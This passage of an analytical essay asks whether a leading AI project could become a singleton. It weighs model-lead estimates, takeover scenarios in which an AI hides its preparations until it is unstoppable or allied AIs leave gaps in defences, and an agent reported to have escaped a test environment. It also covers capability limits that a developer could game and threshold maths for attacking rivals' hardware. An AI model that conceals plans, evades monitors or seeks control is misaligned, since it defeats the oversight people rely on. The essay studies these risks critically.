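Proof of a hard takeoff would not settle premise 3, that the leading project will become a singleton. One project would also have to get ahead of all the others, widen its lead as AI research sped up, and turn that lead into power that nobody could resist. Outsiders can compare models to estimate roughly who is ahead, and repeat the comparison to see whether the lead is growing. But nobody has ever seen a technological lead turn into control of the whole world, so the evidence about that last step comes from history and argument.

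### Who is ahead

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines nine evaluations into an Intelligence Index. In mid-November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on the index with a score of 62, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google's best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 60. OpenAI's previous model had scored 57, so a single upgrade took the company past Google.

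Google had risen even faster. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) had put Google's best model at 50, Anthropic's at 58 and OpenAI's at 57. Five companies each had the top score on at least one of the nine evaluations, so the leader depends partly on the task.

Chinese companies are further behind, and so are most open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Researchers usually measure these gaps by how long ago the best models were only as good as the follower is now. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for two recent models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a figure for cyber capabilities, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports another from a British government institute. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested a leading Chinese model.

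| Follower | Source | Lag behind the best models |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese), December 2026 | Raschka | 93 days |
| Amazon's Ergo (American, open-weight), December 2026 | Raschka | 177 days |
| Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| Best open-weight models, cyber capabilities, August 2026 | Semafor | 4 to 7 months |
| Best open-weight model, cyber capabilities, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
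| DeepSeek V4 Pro (Chinese), April 2026 | CAISI | About 8 months |
| Best Chinese models since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the method. Epoch AI gets a lag of four months by treating an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open-weight model has to score strictly higher, the lag is six months. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index, and it finds that the best scores rise by 14 points a year, which would make the lag about seven months.

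In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 explains why such estimates differ. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so earlier models rarely match the follower's score exactly. An analyst has to compare the follower with the next model above or below it, or fit a smooth curve through all the models.

The best Chinese models are therefore probably three to eight months behind the American leaders, which are much closer to each other. A future singleton would have to stay ahead of its nearest rival, and many developers could be that rival. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of strong Chinese developers.

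### Why public scores can mislead

These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI warns that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so the true gap may be larger than the public one.

The company with the best public scores may not even be the leader. If one company releases each model as soon as it is ready and a second holds each model back for five months, the second will look two months behind when it is really three months ahead. An attacker that relied on public scores would watch the wrong company.

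This problem would probably get worse as takeoff began. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, expects the leading companies to "go quiet" early on, using everyone else's published research while keeping their own discoveries secret. Estimates of the gap based on public information could then become useless within months, even if they had been fairly accurate for years.

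The leader's measured lead also depends on the choice of tests. When Artificial Analysis introduced the October version of its index, the gap between the leader and the best model from an open-weight developer grew from 3 points to 12, although no model had become worse. Private test questions or answers are used in 60% of the new index, and Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. The best models that anyone could download were even further behind, by 26 points. The 12-point gap is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights its developer, Moonshot, had not yet released.

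A better test would be to give the best internal models of several companies the same private questions on the same day. METR's work at Anthropic shows that a company can let outsiders examine unreleased models, but data from one company can't show how far ahead it is.

### How a three-month lead could grow

Buterin said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that if every company's AI improves exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between their abilities stays the same. If the growth rate itself keeps rising, he said, a company that is slightly ahead extends its lead. He thinks the worst case is a sudden leap, because whoever makes it could find all the other improvements before anyone else.

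If AI ability doubles every year, a company with a three-month lead has AI that is about 1.2 times as capable as its rival's. If ability doubles every month, the same lead makes its AI eight times as capable.

If the leader uses its AI to make its research ten times faster while its nearest rival is three months behind, the rival will need three months to reach the point where the leader sped up. In that time, the leader will make as much progress as it would have made in thirty months at the old pace. If the rival's research then becomes ten times faster too, the rival will still be three months behind by the calendar, but that gap will represent thirty months of progress at the old pace.

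The rival's rate of progress is unlikely to stay the same, though. The table shows how the gap changes if the rival speeds up or obtains some of the leader's work.

| What the rival does during the three months | Gap at the end, in months of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|
| Works at the old pace | 30 |
| Works twice as fast until it reaches the leader's starting point, then ten times as fast | 15 |
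| Works five times as fast until it reaches that point, then ten times as fast | 6 |
| Works at the old pace but copies half of the leader's new discoveries as they appear | 15 |
| Steals, at the end, a version of the leader's AI that is one month old | 10 |

Rivals will probably accelerate somewhat, since OpenAI also reports that AI is speeding up its research. Copying could matter just as much, for example through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of pressures including export controls and a crackdown on distillation. If they do, this will be ambiguous evidence that copying helped them to keep up, because the export controls also limit their supply of chips.

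Theft is harder to measure because a company may not discover that its model was stolen until long afterward, if ever. An actor might therefore believe it had a thirty-month lead when it had almost none. DW reports that China's lag has shrunk from as much as five years to a few months, amid accusations that its companies stole intellectual property.

The trend so far gives little support to a runaway lead. Open-weight models were three months behind the leading models on average between January 2023 and October 2025, according to Epoch AI, and four months behind in early 2026. But the gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. If research everywhere becomes twice as fast and the follower stays four months behind, it is missing twice as many discoveries as before. A test for a singleton therefore needs to track the gap in ability as well as in time.

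### From a lead to control

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes how a large lead could give an AI control. In his scenario, an AI becomes better than its developers at designing AI and improves itself until it greatly surpasses people at strategy, persuasion, hacking, technological research and making money. Excelling at one of these may help it acquire the others. It hides its preparations until people can no longer stop it, then acts openly.

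Gaining sole control is easier if takeoff is short compared with the usual time gap between projects. Bostrom also gives reasons why past leaders did not fully use their advantages. Governments avoid enormous gambles, and their officials disagree and leak information. An AI made up of copies that share goals might have fewer of these problems.

Bostrom describes one way control could arise, but offers little evidence of how likely each part is. His account also fits an AI acting for itself better than a company with an obedient AI, because the company would have to prepare in secret while its employees, investors and government could object.

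Kokotajlo argued that a project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if takeoff were gradual. He started from Christiano's prediction that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of thirty years earlier. He guessed, for example, that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the entire world of 1910. If progress becomes 10 times faster, a three-year lead should give the same advantage as a thirty-year lead did, and if it becomes 100 times faster, so should a lead of about four months.

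The comparison with Germany leaves out how much a modern army needs from the rest of the economy. The world of 1910 couldn't have supplied the fuel, spare parts and trade that the Germany of 1939 depended on. Thirty years of better designs might be worth much less to a country that had to build everything itself.

Kokotajlo also argued that a company could keep its lead. AI companies can survive for years on investors' money, so they needn't sell their best discoveries. If research became 10 to 100 times faster, he didn't expect leaks and spying to speed up as much, because people and institutions would be much the same. Soviet spies were inside the Manhattan Project, yet the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology secret, but he thought keeping secrets was much harder for an entire economy than for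 one company.

In his most concrete scenario, a company's one-year lead shrinks to six months through spying, sales and leaks. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but his own multipliers give only 5 to 50 years. The company would therefore have his thirty-year advantage only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as during the Industrial Revolution.

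### Two cars on a slip road

Kokotajlo later found a bigger mistake, which he describes in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the second car remains three seconds behind. Similarly, if all companies keep their discoveries secret, the leader accumulates more and more ideas that the others lack, but its lead in time stays the same.

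Companies also use public research. Kokotajlo imagines that only 10% of the leader's new ideas are its own, and compares the other 90% to a strong wind that pushes the leading car and the car behind it equally. The leading car gains a little distance, but its lead in seconds shrinks sharply. If public discoveries make everyone's research ten times faster, a rival that lacks three months' worth of ideas can catch up in about nine days.

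In the earlier example, the same tenfold acceleration turned three months into thirty because only the leader had the AI that produced it. So it matters a great deal how much of the acceleration is private. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled doesn't show this, since rivals may be getting similar help from their own models. A company could investigate by listing the discoveries that improved its latest model, then recording how many came from outside and how soon competitors found the rest.

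In 2019 Kokotajlo put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more, assuming Christiano was right about the pace. He has since withdrawn the argument behind that estimate, so an actor shouldn't rely on it. He still suspects that if a company did 30% of the strategically relevant research when a takeoff of several years began, it would probably gain a decisive advantage. This is also a guess, but someone could try to measure the company's share of that research.

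Christiano has agreed that a major country could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but he doubts that a smaller body such as a company could. *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of personal notes, takes his reasoning to be that the runners-up would have AI almost as good as the leader's and could use it to fight back. Kokotajlo replies that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagines a company taking over the US government through lobbying and activism rather than by fighting it. The company's technology would make these methods far more effective, and its own AIs would probably have taken over the company first. If he is right, an observer who compared only armies and economies would miss the danger.

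### Would defences improve as well?

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo wrote with Scott Alexander and others, depicts superhuman AI arriving by 2027 and leading by 2030 to either a near-utopia or the death of everyone. In a reply that Kokotajlo reposted as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin accepts the scenario's timeline for the sake of argument but disputes that a superintelligent AI could then kill or overpower humanity so easily. He mainly objects that the leading AI's powers increase enormously in the scenario while everyone else's defences barely change. He argues that a world with the technology to cure cancer and ageing, which the scenario also predicts, should be much better at protecting people.

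He considers three ways an AI might overpower people: engineered diseases, computer attacks and manipulation. People could protect themselves from engineered diseases by cleaning indoor air with filters and ultraviolet light, and by detecting outbreaks much sooner. Defenders could use AI to find and fix security flaws in computer systems before anyone exploits them, and he thinks this eventually favours the defender. People could resist manipulation with the help of their own AI assistants, which would recognise attempts to mislead them.

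His critics object that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any people can list. This is reasonable, but it makes the forecast very hard to test, because no particular defence could be evidence against it. They also point out that in *AI 2027* the best AIs are on the same side. If people depend on those AIs to design their defences, the AIs can leave out whatever would stop them. Hundreds of AI companies might not help, because they would all train similar systems on similar data, and those systems might have similar aims.

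The objection about allied AIs is strong when the danger is an AI takeover. It is much weaker when a company or country is trying to use obedient AI to become a singleton, because its rivals' AIs would be working for the rivals. Buterin's argument therefore counts more against a human singleton than against an AI one. An actor has to decide which of the two it fears, since evidence that defences are improving may rule out a human singleton but leave an AI one almost as likely as before.

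Defences also take time to install. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, used fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users to create working attacks on the browser, for about $1,000 each. Better air filters would take much longer to install, because people would have to make them and fit them in millions of buildings. A fast takeoff favours whoever can act without waiting for such work.

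Researchers could test part of Buterin's claim by regularly measuring how long AI takes to turn a newly discovered flaw into an attack, and how long most users take to receive the fix. If users were getting fixes before attackers could exploit the flaws, a lead in AI would be worth less. Comparable measurements for biology and persuasion would be harder to make, and some experiments would be too dangerous to run.

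### Factories, electricity and nuclear weapons

A leader whose software is thirty months ahead still has the same chips, buildings and power supply as before. It can use its chips more efficiently and design better factories, but someone has to build the factories. Until it has its own supply of chips and electricity, it depends on other companies and governments that could cut it off.

One participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's review suggests that an AI would need at most half of world output, because with that much it could probably win by brute force. If a company starts with 1% of world output and everyone else grows at 3% a year, it would reach half in about seven years by doubling its output every year, or in about seven months by doubling it every month. Either rate of growth would be hard to hide, since it would require mines, factories and power stations. But the company might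 need far less than half if it could win by hacking or persuasion.

Nuclear weapons limit the leader in a different way, because even a few can do terrible damage. If a rival launches 1,000 warheads and the leader's defences stop 99% of them, ten still explode. The leader would need to be extremely confident in a defence never used against a real attack. It would also have to account for submarines whose positions it might not know.

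The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not gain sole control of the world. This is some evidence that a four-year lead in the most powerful weapon may not be enough. But the United States had few bombs at first and never seriously tried to rule everyone, so its case is weak evidence of what a determined leader with a much larger advantage could do.

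Deterrence also works only against some methods. A country can threaten to retaliate if missiles destroy its cities, but it can't credibly threaten nuclear war over a lobbying campaign or a company that offers its government cheaper medicine. An AI that didn't care whether people survived might be harder to deter, although it would still need power stations and chip factories until it could replace them.

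### What would count for and against a singleton

The following observations would be more informative than another ranking of public models.

| | Evidence for a singleton | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Getting ahead | One company's unreleased models beat every rival's by a wide margin on the same private tests | Several companies' unreleased models stay within a few months of each other |
| Extending the lead | The gap in ability widens even though rivals use AI in their own research | Rivals match each major advance within weeks |
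| Turning the lead into control | The leader acquires its own chips and power, and governments stop being able to inspect or restrain it | Defenders fix weaknesses in time, and governments can still shut down the leader's computers |

These observations can provide much stronger evidence against premise 3 than for it. A singleton that arises through AI almost certainly requires a widening lead, but a lead can easily widen without producing a singleton. Suppose observers would see a widening lead in 95% of worlds where the leader eventually takes control and in 40% of worlds where it doesn't. Seeing a widening lead would then have a likelihood ratio of only about 2.4 in favour of a singleton, while seeing rivals keep up would have a ratio of 12 against one.

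By that standard, the evidence from late 2026 counts somewhat against premise 3. Three American companies have released models that score within a few points of each other, and the best Chinese models are only months behind. The main doubt is whether the companies' unreleased models are as close as their released ones. Even if they are, one company could take the lead through a sudden breakthrough that might not have been visible in either set of models a month earlier.

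The power to take control is the hardest part to test because it depends on how everyone else would respond. A company can test whether its AI writes better code than a rival's, but it can't test in the same way whether armies would obey their governments, engineers would disconnect data centres, or frightened countries would pool their chips. An exercise can rehearse some of these responses, but the participants know they are safe. They may also fix the weaknesses it exposes, which would make its results out of date.

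A leader can behave well whether or not it is able to take sole control, so good behavior doesn't show which is true. Ten peaceful years could mean that nobody had the power to take over, or that somebody had it and chose not to use it. Only a successful takeover would prove that the leader had that power, and by then an actor that had waited for proof could no longer do anything about it.

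## Whether the act can be made harmless if the model is wrong

An actor that can't get enough evidence in time could instead look for an act that would do little harm if its world model were wrong. The less harm a mistake would do, the less confident the actor needs to be. Several people have proposed alternatives to destroying hardware, and in November 2026 OpenAI suggested that AI companies stop at agreed levels of capability until they can show that they have adequate safeguards. Most of these would do much less harm than an attack if the actor were wrong, but it is less clear that they would prevent a catastrophe.

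### Limiting the harm of a mistake

Suppose a group shuts down the world's AI data centres because it expects a hard takeoff, and everyone later learns that takeoff would have been gradual. The damage would be smaller if the act had these properties:

- Reversibility: the owners can quickly get the same machines working again. Switching a chip off is reversible, but melting it isn't.
- A selective trigger: the act happens only after an observation that would be very unlikely unless the danger were real.
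- Limited scope: the act affects only the machines that create the danger. A group worried about the largest training runs would leave hospital computers alone.
- Automatic expiry: the effect ends on a set date, so the victims don't have to wait for the actor to admit its mistake.
- Compensation: somebody pays the people who lost property or income.

Expiry and compensation are hard to promise credibly, because an actor strong enough to shut down every AI project can probably also cancel the expiry date and refuse to pay. The promise is more believable if the actor can't break it, for instance because the shutdown ends unless several governments renew it every week, or because a foreign court already holds the money. Even then, the risk of losing the money wouldn't deter a group that expected everyone to die otherwise.

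### What restoring the machines doesn't restore

An act can be physically reversible and still do lasting harm. Suppose a company disables every foreign AI chip for two weeks, then turns them back on undamaged. During the shutdown, the affected governments can't be sure it will end. One of them may take it for the start of an invasion and respond with missiles. Announcing that the shutdown is temporary might not reassure them, because an invader could make the same announcement.

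Other governments would also know that the company could repeat the act. They might hide their chips, stop sharing research or seize the company, which would make a later agreement on AI harder to verify. If another group copied the act on weaker evidence, some of the resulting harm would also be the company's fault.

The delay itself does harm. If AI research would have produced a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, a two-year delay means 200,000 more deaths. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Buterin (2025) calls the harm from delaying technological and economic growth immeasurable and considers stronger measures only for a world in which AI is extremely dangerous and superintelligence may be five years away.

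In the threshold formula, broken equipment and lost time count towards the act's direct harm, C. The risk of war counts towards h, the chance that a mistaken act causes a catastrophe of its own. Making the act physically reversible reduces C but may hardly change h.

### Five proposals compared

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, because nobody has tried any of these proposals.

| Proposal | Cost if the world model is wrong | Strength if it is right | What the actor must verify first |
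|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying rivals' hardware | Very high, including possible deaths and war | High at first, then fading as owners rebuild | All seven premises of the case for attacking |
| Buterin's temporary cut in computing power | High for one or two years, with some lasting distrust | Moderate, since the danger returns afterwards | That nearly all large machines obey the switch, and that nobody can misuse it |
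| Barten's "gentle foom" | Low, apart from alarm and imitation | Unknown, since it depends on how people respond | That the AI is aligned and will switch itself off |
| Fast-running emulations of researchers | Low for outsiders at first | Potentially very high | That the emulations work and stay trustworthy |
| A treaty with inspection | Moderate, mostly slower progress | High while the major powers comply | That inspectors can find hidden chips, and that members will enforce the rules |

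Buterin's proposal comes closest to an attack that can be switched off. Coinspeaker's *Ethereum Co-founder Vitalik Buterin Cites Dangers of AI, Shares Solution* describes a "soft pause" on industrial-scale hardware that would reduce the world's computing power by 99% for a year or two. Buterin has also put the reduction at 90% to 99%. According to U.Today's *AI Pause Button* (2025), the pause would rely on registering hardware, verifying its location and building a special chip into it. Buterin thinks being able to pause at a critical moment would be more useful than banning new data centres now.

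Such a chip could let a machine run only while it received regular authorisations that were valid either for every machine or for none. A company then couldn't pause its rivals without also pausing itself. But manufacturers would have to install the chips years ahead, so a group that suddenly took the lead could not carry out the plan alone.

Suppose AI software keeps doubling in efficiency every six months, the pace that Eth and Davidson estimated. If 90% of the chips were stopped, companies would be back to their old effective computing power after 20 months, before a two-year pause had ended. If 99% were stopped, it would take them 40 months.

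Software would probably improve more slowly during a pause, because experiments need chips, but companies would keep whatever progress they made. If efficiency rose fourfold during a two-year pause, they would have four times as much effective computing power at the end as at the start, which could cause the sudden jump in AI capabilities that the pause was meant to prevent.

### A demonstration that ends itself

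Otto Barten objects to the usual pivotal act because it would require suppressing humanity indefinitely. In his alternative, an aligned AI on the verge of explosive self-improvement shows people what it could do, without harming anyone and while trying hard not to break laws or damage property. It explains that a misaligned AI with the same abilities could kill everyone and that people could prevent this through regulation. It then switches itself off and leaves humanity to decide what to do.

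This act can happen only if AI can improve itself explosively, because that is what it demonstrates. If AI can't, nobody loses much. A successful demonstration gives other people much better evidence than a company's word.

The plan's assumptions about what happens afterwards are weaker. People who had watched a superintelligence behave perfectly might conclude that superintelligence is safe. Others might learn mainly that it is possible, and try harder to build one. The company would still have a copy of the AI, so the shutdown would last only as long as the company left it off. The plan also needs an AI whose alignment somebody has already verified, and an actor with such an AI might have better uses for it.

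### Emulated researchers

Rob Bensinger prefers a version of Yudkowsky's uploading example in which the project runs thousands of very fast emulations of its best thinkers. He thinks the emulations could plausibly monitor AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened, without destroying property on a large scale.

This would let the project postpone any use of force until it knew more. If the emulations ran ten thousand times faster than a human brain, a six-week takeoff would give them about 1,150 years to think. If they found the other projects harmless, they could leave them alone, and the mistaken world model would have done outsiders almost no harm.

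But thinking faster doesn't make a chip factory easier to inspect or a laboratory experiment finish sooner. The emulations might also change over centuries of subjective time, in ways that nobody outside could follow. A project that ran thousands of them and watched every competitor would have many of the powers of a singleton before it damaged any chips. So this act avoids most of the destruction but requires trusting the people in charge, and a mistake about them could be as permanent as any other catastrophe.

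### When to act

A good trigger could lower the confidence the actor needs at the outset much more than reducing the damage could. With a direct harm of 10, a 30% chance of success and no risk of causing a catastrophe, the attack had a threshold of 33%. Suppose the attack will happen only if a test is positive, and the test is positive in 72% of worlds where the world model is true and 2% of worlds where it is false. The actor still needs 33% confidence after a positive result, but only 1.4% before the test.

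Preparing such an act creates risk even if the test never comes out positive, because someone could steal the means of carrying it out or use them by accident. If this risk adds 1 unit of expected harm, the required starting confidence rises from 1.4% to about 8%, even with a test far better than any that exists.

A level of AI capability is a poor trigger for an attack, because AI will probably reach it in a gradual takeoff too. If AI would pass the level in 95% of the worlds where the model is true and 90% of the worlds where it is false, making the attack depend on it lowers the required starting confidence in the model only from 33% to 32%. Capability levels are better triggers for precautions that do little harm, such as a company pausing its own training.

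Treaties could limit the computing power used for training, which inspectors can check more easily than capability. But the right limit changes quickly. Buterin makes a similar criticism of SB-1047, a proposed California law that would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. DeepSeek v3, a strong Chinese model, cost only $6 million, and newer models shift much of the computing from training to use. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, far less than outsiders had assumed. A treaty that restricted only training runs above that size would not have covered those models.

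One estimate suggests that the computing needed for a given ability halved every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that rate continues, a treaty that limits computing would have to lower its limit by a factor of 2.8 every year, or 64 over four years, to keep restricting the same ability. MIRI's 2025 draft agreement to halt AI progress would face this problem for as long as research on algorithms continued.

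A treaty can set a condition for using force that doesn't depend on a forecast. In Yudkowsky's version, members would destroy an unmonitored data centre only if diplomacy had failed. If they suspected the wrong building, its owner could let inspectors in and correct the mistake before anyone attacked. However, the treaty would restrict AI even if the world model was wrong and takeoff was going to be gradual. Members would then have given up years of useful technology, though by agreement and with a chance to renegotiate.

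### OpenAI's proposed limits

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a common yardstick for AI progress. Language models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict text. Perplexity measures how well a model then predicts text it hasn't seen. Researchers usually report its logarithm, which they also call pretraining loss:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next piece of text).

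Lower scores are better. A model that scores 0.8 typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of about 45%, and one that scores 0.7 gives it about 50%. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's scores have fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to less than 0.8 for its newest models. As scores fell, the models became able to converse fluently, then to do expert-level cybersecurity work and solve open mathematical problems.

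Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores of around 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well, and models to become more aware that someone is testing them. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they can monitor AI in a specified new way, such as with a successor to the current monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

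A week later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of having no limits. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that it doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

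The proposal has clear advantages when the world model is uncertain. Each company would stop only its own training, so if the limit was unnecessary, the main harm would be delay. OpenAI had already accepted such a delay in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a test environment.

The proposed pause would last until developers reach a milestone, with no fixed end date. In a comment on a LessWrong post by Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. The pause might then last much longer than planned, or end because the companies lost patience.

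Companies may also have little time to agree. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits a trend to OpenAI's figures and finds that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would take about four and a half years at the old rate and about eight months at the new one.

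This sevenfold acceleration also shows how a trigger based on pace could go wrong. An actor that had resolved to attack if the loss began to fall five times as fast would have attacked in 2026. Yet the new trend looks so steep partly because this measure missed earlier progress. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. Toby Ord also worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. The blog's author doubts this, but OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

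### What perplexity leaves out

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He finds pretraining loss useful for research and published Anthropic's own figures. But he argues that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit because it misses much of what makes models capable. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks such as coding and solving scientific problems.

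Faisal cites Kaplan's figures, in which the OpenAI models GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, from 0.902 to 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A minimum allowed loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but score 130, 133 and 140.

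A company could also make its model look weaker than it is by raising the model's loss. Stein-Perlman thinks developers could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely reducing the abilities they care about. Davidmanheim agrees that a developer could easily sabotage a model's score on a known set of text, but thinks most other plausible measures are even easier to manipulate.

Companies also divide text into pieces, called tokens, in different ways. Suppose two equally good models each have a loss of 2 per word. One splits the average word into 2 tokens and the other into 2.5. Their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8, so a limit of 0.9 would stop only the second. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. OpenAI employees replied that they could easily adjust for this.

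A limit on pretraining might make AI less safe. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) relays Kaplan's concern that companies would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models. Stein-Perlman adds that if China stole all the accumulated discoveries, the companies would probably abandon the limit at once. He would rather restrict computing power directly or make companies wait before they deploy new models.

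Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measurements: how capable a model is after all its training, whether it can evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working at the companies would check the results. The last measurement is the most relevant to a hard takeoff, and the monitoring test helps show whether anyone would notice a misaligned AI in time.

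How to combine the measurements depends on the response they trigger. Suppose there are three independent measurements, and each gives a warning in 80% of dangerous worlds and 20% of safe ones. If the response requires all three warnings, it occurs in 51% of dangerous worlds and fewer than 1% of safe ones. If any one warning is enough, it occurs in 99% of dangerous worlds and 49% of safe ones. The stricter rule would be better for anything destructive, while the looser one might be acceptable for a short pause in a company's own training. In practice the warnings would not be independent, because a single misleading model could affect all of them.

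### Too mild to work

In the simplest version of the threshold formula, halving an act's direct harm halves the confidence it requires. If the attack's direct harm falls from 10 to 5 and its chance of success stays at 30%, the threshold falls from 33% to 17%. But if the milder attack is also only half as likely to work, the threshold is still 33%. If its chance of success falls to 10%, the threshold rises to 50%, so the milder attack requires more confidence than the original.

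Mild acts do worse if the actor also allows for the chance that a mistaken act causes a catastrophe. The catastrophe's harm is still 100 in each row.

| Direct harm | Chance of success | Chance that a mistaken act causes a catastrophe | Threshold against doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 30% | 10% | 38% |
| 5 | 15% | 10% | 60% |
| 5 | 30% | 5% | 29% |
| 5 | 15% | 5% | 50% |

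Halving the direct harm alone now lowers the threshold by only a quarter. Halving all three quantities leaves it at 50%. Sparing equipment would therefore do little to make an attack safer if the attack was still as likely to start a war.

An act with a low threshold also isn't necessarily the best choice. Suppose a public warning does 1 unit of harm, can't cause a catastrophe and has a 5% chance of preventing one. The warning is better than doing nothing if the actor's confidence is above 20%, but above 54% the attack in the first row has a higher expected value. If the warning had a 15% chance of working, the attack would be better only above 76% confidence, and if it had a 20% chance, only above 95%. Improving the mild options may do more to prevent a wrongful attack than designing a gentler attack would.

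Yudkowsky would reply that weak acts don't work. If the warning has no chance of success, it doesn't matter that it would do little harm. Bensinger's view leaves more room for gentle acts. He compares a pivotal act to a key that opens a particular lock, rather than to a desperate gamble, so the right act might be powerful without being destructive. He hopes the emulations would be like this. The actor would still need a very powerful AI, though, and would have to be right to trust it.

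Bensinger also opposes any added step that would delay a careful project and isn't crucial for alignment. By that standard, a weekly vote by several governments could be a dangerous delay. But the same vote might stop an actor with a mistaken world model from causing a disaster.

An actor could try to satisfy both concerns by starting with mild measures and using stronger ones only if those fail. It might issue a public warning, then ask for inspections, then support a temporary cut in computing power. If takeoff lasts ten years, it can spend a year on each step and stop as soon as the danger turns out smaller than it feared. It has only two weeks for each step in a six-week takeoff, and a careless rival that hears the warning may use that time to move its chips.

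## Who should judge the evidence

Several companies and governments may one day be able to shut down everyone else's AI projects, and each will judge the evidence for itself. Suppose an attack would be a mistake, and each of ten such groups has an independent 5% chance of deciding to attack. The chance that at least one attacks is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

When any one of several actors can act alone, the one who acts tends to be the one who most overestimates the act's value. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It happens even if all the actors want the common good and underestimate the act's value as often as they overestimate it.

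### The most optimistic actor decides

In their model, each actor estimates an act's value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, a single actor has a 16% chance of mistaking the act for a good one. The chance that at least one actor makes this mistake grows quickly with the number of actors.

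| Actors able to act alone | Chance of a mistaken act if each has a 5% chance of error | If each has a 16% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 16% |
| 2 | 10% | 29% |
| 4 | 19% | 50% |
| 10 | 40% | 82% |
| 20 | 64% | 97% |

Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that everyone else at the auction thought the item was worth less than the winner paid. A clearer case of a bad unilateral act came in 1859, when Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia. Many other people could have done the same. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

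The actors don't all need to have the ability at the same time. If it spreads as fast as Yudkowsky expects dangerous AI to spread, six projects will have it two years after the first. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly using it, the chance that at least one does is 26%. The true figure could be higher, because an actor that stands to gain power is more likely to err in favour of acting.

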